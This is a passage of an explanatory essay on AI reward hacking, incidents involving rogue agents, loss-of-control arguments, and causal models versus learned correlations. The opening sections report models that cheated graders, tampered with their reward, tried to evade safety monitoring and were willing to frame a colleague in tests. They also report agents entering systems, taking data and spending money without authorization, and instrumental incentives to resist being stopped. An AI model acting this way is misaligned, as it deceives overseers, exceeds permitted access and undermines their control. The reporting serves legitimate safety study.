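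Misbehaviour beyond cheating was much less consistent. In the four runs where models learned to cheat from documents alone, they gave misaligned answers between 5.7% and 12.8% of the time, averaged across six tests. Most of the increase came from one test of whether a model would frame a colleague, where rates ranged from 15% to 65%. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt, the largest model's overall misalignment rate fell.

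Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, produced a stronger result with a much more capable model. They trained it on 80 of Anthropic's training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring, choosing only ones that models could cheat in. The trained model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations to get a better score. It also tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never carried out such attacks.

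That comparison cannot fully separate the effect of cheating from the effect of more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's released models provide a rough check because they also had extensive reinforcement learning, but with fewer flawed environments. None of those tested behaved as badly in the same simulations. Cheating is therefore a plausible cause, although Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it credits its own quality control for the difference.

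The cheating model also behaved well in tests with no apparent grader. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything was wrong. A developer who relied on those tests might have released the model.

### The incidents of 2026

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, most happened in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. Agents entered systems or took data without permission, and one spent money it was not authorized to spend. In one case, an automated grader marked as correct some answers that had been obtained without permission. Bengio argues that earlier training had probably rewarded successful cheating in the same way, because a scoring program still awards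 points when it fails to detect cheating.

By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

These counts show that serious misbehaviour happens but not how often. After finding that Claude models had broken into real systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found four incidents of that severity. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which the model was told it had no internet access, but an outside contractor had mistakenly left the connection open. Such incidents therefore seem very rare, but this estimate is rough because the search relied partly on Claude to review the records, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four.

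Anthropic also looked for the cause in its training data. One of the models had kept explaining away evidence that its targets were real, and the investigators thought training might have encouraged this. They found no single cause, and the tendency did not increase over the training runs they examined. This is some evidence that rewards are not the only cause. Anthropic does think flawed training environments contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour, but says other factors contribute too.

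The scale of modern training makes such flaws hard to avoid. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as tasks that models could cheat on or that did not work. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

### Repairs, and what rewards do not explain

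Some later models have behaved better. In Anthropic's simulation of its most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model originally involved, took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. OpenAI has changed its training process in response to its own incidents. It told Forlini that it had improved how it grades models for alignment and blocked them from the live internet during training and evaluation. It also extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs.

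Anthropic's newer models take fewer harmful actions than earlier ones, which supports the view that developers can make learned systems safer by finding and fixing faults. But a model trained to satisfy graders may also do well on safety tests because it treats them as another thing to be graded on. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour might teach such a model only what graders currently reward.

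Evidence from groups of agents is also mixed. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter reported it.

Unwanted aims could also come from pre-training, in which models learn to imitate text written by people pursuing their own goals. Bengio suggests that the models pick up some of those goals. People often write about wanting to survive and to control their circumstances. Golechha and colleagues found a hint of a related effect in two of their four models, where training on documents about cheating raised the rate of misaligned answers before any reward training began. A developer who removed every flawed reward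 might still have a model that sometimes acts as if it wanted to avoid being replaced.

### From cheating to loss of control

People can still switch off a model that cheats on its tests. The argument that they could lose control of AI depends on *instrumental goals*, such as staying in operation and gaining control over one's surroundings, which help with almost any aim. Bengio says a system can behave as if it had such goals even if it isn't conscious and nobody chose them.

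A causal influence diagram shows when the danger arises. Suppose an agent's operators can stop it, and stopping it would reduce its reward. If the agent can influence the operators' ability to stop it, there is a path in the diagram from the agent's decision, through that ability, to the reward. The agent then has an incentive to weaken that ability, just as the coding agent had an incentive to alter the tests. Developers can remove the path by counting only rewards from the current task, provided that the operators wait until the task is over before they intervene. Consistent with this, Qi and colleagues found no sign that the model they trained sought to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the current task. But if a task lasts for months, operators will probably need to interrupt it partway through, which would restore the path.

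*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, describes systems that pursue reward as safer in many ways than systems that secretly plan to take over. Separate copies of a reward-seeking model usually have no common goal, since each pursues only its own score, and many would settle for something easy to provide. The group still expects an enormous risk of losing control if reward-seeking systems become vastly more capable than people. Such a system might secure its score more reliably by controlling the people who award it than by doing what they want.

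Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training AI on human preferences and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks loss of control could happen soon. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge and nobody, including the US president, could stop them. He put the risk for the coming year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

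Christiano's figures are personal judgements and depend on how quickly AI improves. In an interview described in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that removing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models. For AI far beyond human ability, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping it under control, and he hopes AI systems will help find a solution. Bengio would change the training itself so that it no longer rewards a system for the effects of its actions.

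## What does a causal model provide that a learned correlation does not?

An AI system with no bad aims can still do serious harm if it is wrong about what its actions will cause. This is the main reason for claim A, the view that AI should reason from causal models. A well-known medical case shows how a model can learn a true pattern from accurate records and still give dangerous advice.

### The asthma rule

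In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one program, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

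The most accurate models in the study were neural networks. On one set of records, a network scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. The score is the chance that a model rates a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from the network, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, it might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia. They chose logistic regression because they could read the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

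The following figures are invented, but they show how such a pattern can arise.

| Invented figures | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients in intensive care | 90% | 20% |
| Death rate in intensive care | 6% | 4% |
| Death rate on the ordinary ward | 20% | 10% |
| Death rate overall | 7.4% | 8.8% |

The overall death rate in the bottom row follows from the other three rows. It is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.4% for asthmatic patients and 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.8% for the others. Asthmatic patients die less often overall, although they die more often in intensive care and twice as often on the ward.

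The overall rates predict how many patients will die if the hospital keeps treating people as it does now. Insurers need that prediction, and Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the original pneumonia model is good for insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment. A doctor with one free bed needs to know how much the bed would help each patient. If the death rates in the table reflect the effect of care, giving beds to 100 asthmatic patients would prevent 14 deaths, compared with 6 for 100 other patients.

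Suppose the hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of them asthmatic. Its doctors fill 270 intensive-care beds, and about 87 patients die. If the hospital instead used a model that had learned only the overall rates, and gave the beds to the patients with the highest predicted risk, all 270 would go to patients without asthma. Every asthmatic patient would go to the ward, where 20 of them would die instead of about 7, and total deaths would rise to about 94. If the hospital gave the beds to the patients who would benefit most from intensive care, about 86 would die.

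The model's prediction for asthmatic patients was accurate only while doctors kept giving them beds. More records from the same hospital would have made the 7.4% estimate more precise, but no more useful for deciding who needs a bed.

### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or higher.

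| Level | Question about asthmatic patients | Answer in the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How often do they die? | 7.4% |
| Doing | How often would they die if the hospital put them all on the ward? | 20% |
| Imagining otherwise | If one died on the ward, how likely is it that intensive care would have saved that patient? | Between 70% and 100% |

A *structural causal model* can answer all three. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a set of variables, a function that computes each one from its direct causes, and a set of background factors with their probabilities. The hospital needs three functions:

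- asthma = U₁
- care = f(asthma, U₂)
- death = g(asthma, care, U₃)

The U terms stand for everything the model leaves out. The function f describes how doctors choose where to send patients. To keep g simple, let U₃ be a random number between 0 and 1, and suppose a patient dies if U₃ is below the death rate for that kind of patient in that place.

An *intervention* sets a variable by outside action. Pearl writes it with the *do-operator*, as in do(care = ward). To work out its effect, we replace the second equation with "care = ward" and keep the other two. Observing that a patient is on the ward changes none of the equations and only picks out the patients whom doctors chose to send there.

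These two operations can give different answers. In the invented hospital, 10.1% of the patients on the ward die, but few of those patients have asthma. If the hospital put everyone on the ward, the rate would be higher. Pearl calculates it by averaging over the whole population:

P(death | do(ward)) = Σ P(death | ward, z) × P(z) = 20% × 0.1 + 10% × 0.9 = 11%

Here z is whether the patient has asthma, and the sum covers both possibilities.

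The gap is small in this case, but in others it can be large enough to reverse a decision. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary drug whose takers survive 74% of the time, against 32% for everyone else. Yet survival would be 25% if all patients took the drug and 40% if none did. The drug looks effective because doctors mostly give it to people with a natural resistance to the disease.

Questions at the third level are about what would have happened to a particular patient. An asthmatic patient who died on the ward must have had a U₃ below 0.20. The same patient would have died in intensive care only if U₃ was below 0.06, so the chance that an intensive care bed would have saved them is 14/20, or 70%. In a second hospital, intensive care might save everyone who would have died on the ward but kill a different 6% through complications. There, a bed would certainly have saved the patient.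 The death rates are still 20% and 6%, so even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish the two hospitals. The difference matters when investigators want to know whether a particular decision caused an accident.

Some statisticians object to this framework. *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, expresses doubt that the do-operator "makes sense as a general construct". The hospital example suggests one reason for caution. A hospital can carry out do(care = ward), but do(asthma = none) doesn't specify how to remove a patient's asthma, and different methods could affect the lungs differently.

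### The same records can fit several causal models

European countries with more storks tend to have more births. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, point out that three causal models fit this correlation equally well: storks bring babies, babies attract storks, or something else, such as economic development, affects both. The models predict different outcomes if a country bred more storks, but no one can distinguish them using only data on storks and births.

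Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any structural causal model, another one generates exactly the same observations but gives a different answer about some intervention. More observations of the same kind therefore cannot settle every causal question, and Bengio notes that even infinite data would not. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) similarly shows that causal inference without substantive assumptions works only for a "meager" set of models, meaning a mathematically negligible one.

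Getting a causal answer from observations requires additional assumptions. A causal quantity is *identifiable* if every model that satisfies the assumptions and fits the data gives the same value for it. Pearl describes a procedure that takes the assumptions, the question and the data, and either produces a formula for the answer or shows that the quantity is not identifiable.

In the hospital, the 20% figure for do(ward) depends on assuming that nothing unrecorded affects both where patients go and whether they die. Suppose this is false. Perhaps doctors left 10% of asthmatic patients on the ward because they were too frail to benefit from intensive care, and these patients would have died 20% of the time anywhere. The other 90% were sturdier and would have died 6% of the time anywhere. Every number in the hospital's records stays the same, but putting all asthmatic patients on the ward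 would now result in a death rate of

0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.4%.

If the same is true of the other patients, their rate on the ward would be 8.8%. Intensive care has no effect in this version of the hospital, so the model that seemed dangerous gives the right figures for the ward.

The hidden factor could also have the opposite effect. If doctors kept only the mildest asthma cases on the ward, 40% of the patients sent to intensive care might have died had they stayed on the ward, and the death rate under do(ward) would be 38%. The records contain ward outcomes for only 10% of asthmatic patients. Without an assumption about the other 90%, the death rate under do(ward) could be anywhere from 2% to 92%.

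Pearl acknowledges that the data can neither support nor refute the assumption in a model like this one, where an arrow connects every pair of variables. A trial that assigned beds at random would settle this, but Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to get better data. The real pneumonia records were less informative than the invented ones because they covered patients' history, examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but not the care that patients went on to receive.

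Sometimes a different assumption can replace the one about hidden factors. Farahmand (2023), in *A System Engineering Approach to AI Security and Safety*, imagines engineers who suspect that a faulty braking system caused a driverless car to crash. A security expert warns that a cyberattack, of which they have no record, might have affected both the brakes and the crash. The engineers can still estimate the effect of the brakes if they know how each car reacted to the obstacle. They estimate how the braking system changes the car's reaction, then how the reaction changes the risk of a crash among cars with the same brakes, and combine the two. This works only if the brakes affect crashes entirely through the reaction and the attack affects the reaction only through the brakes, so the estimate would be wrong if the attack also blinded the car's sensors.

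### Finding graphs that nobody has written down

The hospital model was easy to draw because doctors knew what influenced what. *Causal discovery* is the attempt to infer the arrows from data. One family of methods looks for variables that are unrelated overall but become related once a third variable is held fixed.

Suppose a dam's gate follows a timetable, so its setting is unrelated to the rain. Among days when the water level did not rise, the two are related, because if it rained on such a day, the gate was probably open. This pattern suggests that rain and the gate setting both affect the water level, and not the reverse. Many other patterns don't show which way the effects run. For example, rain affects the water level, which affects the gauge reading, but the data would show the same pattern of dependence if the gauge reading affected the water level and the water level affected the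 rain.

These methods typically assume that causes do not cancel out exactly, a condition known as *faithfulness*. If a skilled operator controlled the gate instead of a timetable, and opened it just enough to offset the rain, the water level would no longer vary with the rain. A discovery program might then conclude that rain has no effect on the water level. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) gives a set of equations in which one variable directly affects another but their correlation is exactly zero. This limitation is awkward for AI safety because the systems that people most want to understand are often ones that somebody is already controlling.

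Data from several places can help show which of two variables causes the other. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of high and low stations, but altitude should affect temperature in about the same way in both. A rule for guessing altitude from temperature would change between the countries, which suggests that altitude affects temperature rather than the reverse. Whether models chosen this way work in new conditions has to be tested separately.

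By late 2026 researchers had many causal discovery methods but little agreement on how to choose between them. Kugler and colleagues argue that the field has no shared standards for comparing its assumptions, many of which cannot be tested. A good benchmark score is also sometimes weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere. In many artificial datasets, variables further along the causal chain tend to vary more, so a program can recover much of the causal order by sorting them by how much they vary.

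Tests on real systems are smaller and harder to score. *FoundCause* (2026) describes a discovery model trained only on artificial causal systems and tested on 14 real and partly real benchmarks, the largest with 46 variables. Laboratory devices with a known causal structure provide a clearer test because researchers can set the variables themselves. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, lists one such project, CausalChambers, as a benchmark.

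Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tested causal discovery in a harder setting in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*. They collected 31 quarters of records from 2,901 American companies and asked which of 71 types of corporate action directly affected which of 11 items in the accounts. Discovery methods scored between 0.528 and 0.700 at ranking the items each action directly affected above the others, where guessing would score 0.5. A simple correlation between actions and later results scored 0.824. Part of that score came from items that were easy to guess whatever the action, but the discovery methods still did no better than correlation after the researchers removed this advantage.

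The result doesn't prove that the methods were wrong, because the answer key came from experts' judgements, not experiments, and the annotators agreed unanimously on only 95 of the 222 effects labelled direct. More than half of the actions were also too rare to show a small effect reliably. But much of the data in business and medicine has similar flaws, so a company could not safely trust a graph that a discovery program produced from such records.

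*Causal representation learning* tries to find the variables as well as the causal arrows between them, which is harder. A robot's camera supplies millions of pixels but no variable called "cube". Schölkopf and colleagues describe a robot finger that moves and knocks a cube. Many pixels change, but only a few variables change if the scene is described by the positions of the finger and the cube. A learning system could therefore search for a description in which most actions change only a few variables.

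Much of this work still concerns what a system could recover in principle. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) proves that its method can find the hidden variables and the causal graph if the structure is linear and there is unlimited data from enough different environments. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes recovering blocks of variables, without separating the variables inside each block, as a weaker but often more realistic aim. Neither result is close to a method for extracting a reliable causal model of a hospital from its raw records. For now, people who want a causal model reliable enough for important decisions will have to write much of it themselves or carefully check one that a machine proposes.

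### What people can check

When people have a good causal model, they can use it to predict the effects of an action before taking it. In the hospital, they could have predicted the extra deaths among asthmatic patients with a few lines of arithmetic before giving the learned model control of the beds. A system trained by reinforcement learning can also learn the effects of its actions by acting and observing the results, but in a hospital it might learn about asthma from patients' deaths.

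A causal graph also makes assumptions easier to challenge. Bareinboim and colleagues explain that the important claims are in the missing arrows, each of which means one thing does not directly affect another. A nurse looking at the hospital's graph might point out that doctors also consider how frail a patient looks, and that nobody records this. The data would never have revealed the problem, but someone who knew the ward could find it quickly. The nurse could not have found it by looking at a neural network that output only a risk score.

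The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a related argument for models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she warns that an explanation added afterwards to an unreadable model can misrepresent how the model works. She also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate.

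Caruana and colleagues' later work on pneumonia supports her point about accuracy. They trained a readable model on records of 14,199 patients, and it scored 0.857, slightly better than the less readable methods they compared it with. The model learned the asthma pattern again. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, which researchers had not noticed in the 1990s study. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more aggressive treatment explained these patterns too.

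But a model can be readable without being causal. Caruana and colleagues warn that theirs was "still based on correlation". People could see the strange result for asthma, but they needed to know about intensive care to understand it. Deleting asthma from the model would have been a crude repair. In the invented hospital, the edited model would have treated asthma as harmless when it doubled the risk on the ward, and it might still have learned some of the original pattern from related symptoms such as wheezing.

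Causal models also become harder to check as they grow. A nurse can inspect a graph with three variables, but a general-purpose AI would need a model of far more of the world than any person could review. And a correct causal model doesn't give a system better aims. A coding agent with an accurate model of how it earns its reward could work out that altering the tests is easier than fixing the program.

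## Do models built on causes fail less often when conditions change?

In most tests on real data, models that predict only from causes have lost at least as much accuracy as other models when conditions changed. A difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in is called *distribution shift*. It can happen when a hospital buys new scanners or starts to admit different patients. Supporters of causal AI expect it to lose less accuracy in a new hospital, country or year, because causes tend to keep working in the same way while other correlations change. The reasons for the test results matter for claim A, the view that AI should reason from causal models.

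### What the theory predicts

Suppose doctors want to estimate how severe a patient's disease is. They know the patient's past exposure to the sun, which causes the disease, and a symptom score, which is an effect of it. In this invented example, each quantity is measured from the average patient:

- severity = exposure + chance
- symptom = *s* × severity + noise

Exposure, chance and noise are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The number *s* is how strongly the symptom reflects the disease, and it equals 1 in the training hospital. The most accurate rule for that hospital estimates severity as half the exposure plus half the symptom score. A rule based only on the cause estimates that severity equals exposure. The table gives each rule's average squared error in a new hospital.

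| Symptom strength *s* in the new hospital | Cause only | Cause and symptom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as in training) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −1 (reversed) | 1 | 3.5 |

The cause-only rule has the same error everywhere because the first equation never changes. The other rule has half that error under the original conditions and remains more accurate until the symptom has lost about 62% of its strength. Beyond that point, its error is larger and can grow without limit.

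Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, restate the general result. If the mechanism that produces the outcome stays fixed and the data include all the outcome's direct causes, the causal rule has the smallest possible worst-case error across all interventions on the features. Another rule may still be more accurate in a particular hospital.

### Training a model to ignore what changes

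Developers often don't know which features are causes. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a training method that needs no causal graph, only data from several environments, such as different hospitals. Ordinary training pools the data and minimises the total error. Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, adds a condition:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where for every training environment *e*, w minimises Rᵉ(v∘Φ) over all v

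Here Φ turns the raw data into features, w turns the features into a prediction, and Rᵉ is the average error in environment *e*. The condition requires a single w that, given those features, minimizes the error in every environment.

Suppose the symptom has strength 1 in one training hospital and 0 in another. If Φ passes on both exposure and symptom, the best weights are 1/2 for each in the first hospital, and 1 for exposure and 0 for the symptom in the second. No single w is best in both hospitals, so this pair of features fails IRM's condition. If Φ passes on only exposure, the best weight is 1 in both hospitals, so the condition holds.

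Two hospitals are too few for IRM to single out the causal rule. If Φ adds exposure and symptom together into one feature, the best weight on that sum is a half in both hospitals, so this rule passes too. Its total error is 0.5 + 1.5, the same as the causal rule's 1 + 1, so IRM does not favor either. Adding a third hospital where the symptom is reversed would make the summed rule fail. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* also showed that the practical version of IRM can miss the stable pattern even in very simple problems, and can then do worse than ordinary training in new environments.

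### The brake light

In imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, and it can mistake an effect of those actions for their cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives as its main example a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the recorded braking very well by braking when the light is on. On the road it then fails to brake for pedestrians, because the light stays off until it brakes. An identical network that cannot see the dashboard has to learn to brake in response to pedestrians, and it drives well.

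De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. In Pong, this made the network better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings it had not trained on, but worse at playing. They also cite another team's results from networks trained to drive in a realistic video game, with and without a record of the car's recent path. The network with the record predicted the expert's driving better, but it drove an average distance of 145, against 269 for the other network, and needed an average of 2.9 interventions, against 1.3. It also had about twice as many collisions, although those counts varied a lot.

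To fix this, they trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then looked for the subset that held the real causes. They did this by letting the network act and measuring its results, or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. This took far fewer questions to the expert than the most widely used alternative. As with the hospital records, the recordings alone were not enough to tell whether the light caused the braking, but a few interventions were.

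### Ordinary training holds its own

In the driving example, the shift was severe and the misleading feature was easy to identify. Results for causal methods have been much less favorable in broader tests.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the four people who proposed IRM, ran one of these tests. They built DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets with several environments each, and used it to compare nine algorithms. They complained that researchers often proposed methods for unseen conditions without saying how to choose the methods' settings, a serious omission because nobody can tune a model on conditions they haven't seen. They used three explicit ways of choosing settings and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best results on all seven datasets.

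Nastl and Hardt tested the causal prediction more directly, on 16 tasks using records about health, employment, education, benefits and voting. For each task, they consulted published research and sorted the features by their relation to the outcome. For diabetes, they classed education and past smoking as causes, high blood pressure as an effect, and obesity as "arguably causal", because obesity can lead to diabetes but diabetes treatment can also increase weight. They then trained about 42,000 models on the different sets of features and tested them in new places or groups of people.

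Models using all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within statistical error, in both familiar and new conditions. When conditions changed, they lost significantly less accuracy in seven tasks than models limited to clear causes. The causal models lost less in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital. They did so by predicting survival for nearly every patient, which can keep the loss small at another hospital but is no use to a doctor.

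Nastl and Hardt were able to run IRM and four other causal training methods on eight tasks, and none of the methods did better than ordinary training on the arguably causal features in any of them. Causal discovery programs rarely identified any causes. One classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, but it is more plausible that unemployment reduced the number of weeks worked.

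Restricting a model to features selected by a causal method can make its predictions worse even when conditions don't change. In the hospital study *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering* (November 2026), a model using all the features explained 76.1% of the variation in how long patients stayed. The same kind of model explained 74.5% with 21 features chosen by a causal method. But when the researchers kept only the three features that their causal method selected across the pooled patient groups, the model explained 52% in one group and 21% in another.

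### Why the theory and the tests disagree

One explanation is that the features labelled as causes did not behave like causes. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three of the tasks where the causal models had done worst. Many of the supposed causes had the least stable relationship with the outcome, including race and place of birth in the task of predicting income. Many non-causal features hardly shifted. Machlanski and colleagues suggest that some labels were wrong or that unrecorded factors affected the results, and conclude that the tests did not meet the theory's assumptions.

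Nastl and Hardt agree that their results don't contradict the theory. They think its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, and that supporters of causal methods should now produce real datasets where these methods succeed. That seems fair, because if researchers who consult the medical literature can't pick features that behave like stable causes, a hospital probably can't either. Nastl and Hardt also question whether causes are as stable as the theory needs. Smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee, for example, but did much less in California. A more complete causal model might explain the difference, but only if someone had recorded what caused it.

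Another explanation is that non-causal features are often useful. Doctors, for example, diagnose a disease from its symptoms, which are effects. When Nastl and Hardt added known effects of the outcome to the causes, accuracy in new conditions improved in all five tasks where they could try it. Their test also partly compared models that had a lot of information with causal models that had very little. For deaths in hospital, they counted only 5 of 7,491 features as clear causes.

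The shifts may also have been too mild. In the invented hospital, ignoring the symptom helps only after the symptom has lost most of its predictive strength. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks contain no shift in which relying on unstable correlations would lower a model's accuracy. Their evidence is that models with higher accuracy in familiar conditions usually have higher accuracy in the new ones too. If the new conditions had broken a correlation that the best models relied on, those models should have ranked lower.

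Tests with stronger shifts support causal methods more, but not decisively. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), researchers added an extremely strong misleading correlation to medical data and then reversed it. Models trained the ordinary way did worse than random guessing. Methods designed for new conditions did better, but still performed poorly compared with a model trained on data without the misleading correlation. In an example from *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023), a causally constrained model had more error in familiar conditions and less once the relationships among the features changed, as the theory predicts.

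The type of shift matters as well as its size. *Domain Generalization: A Tale of Two ERMs* argues that ordinary training has been hard to beat mainly where the mix of cases changes but each kind of case still leads to the same outcome. For example, a new hospital might have older patients, but patients of the same age have the same risk as before. If risk at the same age differs between hospitals, giving the model information about the hospital can help. IRM does almost the opposite, looking for a rule that ignores the differences between environments.

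### An average can hide a disaster

Most of these comparisons rank models by average accuracy, but a safety engineer would also want to know the worst case. Suppose 100 hospitals use the invented disease model, and the symptom is reversed in one of them. The average error is 0.53 for the rule that uses the symptom and 1 for the causal rule, so the symptom rule would score much better on a benchmark that uses average error. But its error in the one unusual hospital is 3.5. The causal rule would have the lower average error only if the symptom were reversed in more than a sixth of the hospitals.

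Something similar happens in real data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of cases where models that were more accurate in familiar conditions did worse, the reverse of the usual pattern. These groups sometimes made up more than half of the test set. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* gives the example of chest X-ray models that improved overall but got worse for patients with an enlarged heart or certain lung conditions. Because the researchers searched specifically for such groups, their results show that the groups exist but not how often a hospital would run into one.

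Methods based on causal ideas have sometimes done better when judged by performance in their worst environment. The method in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), which tries to separate causes from effects, was competitive with other methods on average accuracy but beat all of them on this measure.

Developers of the largest models can instead train on so much data that few conditions are new. This can work well, but it doesn't necessarily make a model better at handling conditions missing from its training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* tested this by training CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on large collections of web images with certain styles removed. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles depended on having trained on similar images. More data would help a medical model work in another country's hospitals,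 but no archive covers a disease that has not appeared yet or weather more extreme than any on record.

### When fairness, privacy and accuracy pull apart

A hospital needs its model to be fair and private as well as accurate, and some researchers think this strengthens the case for causal models. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, describe each of these goals as a demand that the model's behaviour stay the same when something else changes:

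- For fairness, it should stay the same when a protected characteristic such as age changes.
- For privacy, it should hardly change if one person's record is removed from the training data.
- For robustness, it should perform equally well in another hospital.

Training a model for accuracy on existing records can make it less reliable when conditions change, because it learns to use any correlation that improves accuracy, including correlations with age or with one hospital's equipment. But a developer who forces the model to ignore everything related to age may also make it ignore laboratory results that vary with age for good medical reasons.

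A causal graph can ease this conflict by separating the routes through which age affects the outcome. Binkyte and colleagues illustrate this with 6,000 simulated patients and a model that predicts whether they will return to hospital within 30 days. They treat age's effect on readmission through laboratory results as legitimate, but its direct effect and its effect through insurance type as unfair. The hospital's policies also affect readmission, while its equipment changes the data without affecting readmission. Someone with the graph can keep the laboratory results and the hospital's identity and drop everything else.

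The resulting causal model scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A second method, which used only partial causal knowledge and trained on more hospitals, was the most robust.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. The fairness score measured how much a prediction changed with the patient's insurance type, but the causal model never received that information, so it could not fail the test. The explainability score was the share of the predictions' variation that came from approved features, and the causal model used only those features. It was also the only model that received the hospital's identity directly, which may explain some of its accuracy. On robustness, the result most relevant to distribution shift, the causal model did worse than a method that lacked the graph but had trained on four extra simulated hospitals.

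Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including that they tested a single simulated system whose true graph they already knew. The simulation illustrates well what a correct graph makes possible. The rest of their case reinterprets earlier studies. They call for benchmarks that measure several goals together and for more datasets with causal labels and records of interventions. Without these, it is hard to know how much a causal model would help in a real hospital with an imperfect graph. They also accept that some conflicts are about values. Even if age does affect a patient's risk, people may disagree about whether a decision should depend on it.

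### Where causal knowledge still helps

The tests are evidence against discarding every feature that isn't a cause, but that is a crude use of a causal model. It is better to ask which relationships a particular change is likely to affect. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give the example of a skin-cancer model that moves to a population with different skin tones. One symptom will clearly look different, so the model should not rely on it in the old way. Another may be unaffected, so ignoring it could waste useful information. Causal knowledge narrows the choice to two models, one with the second symptom and one without, and a few diagnosed patients from the new population can help decide between them.

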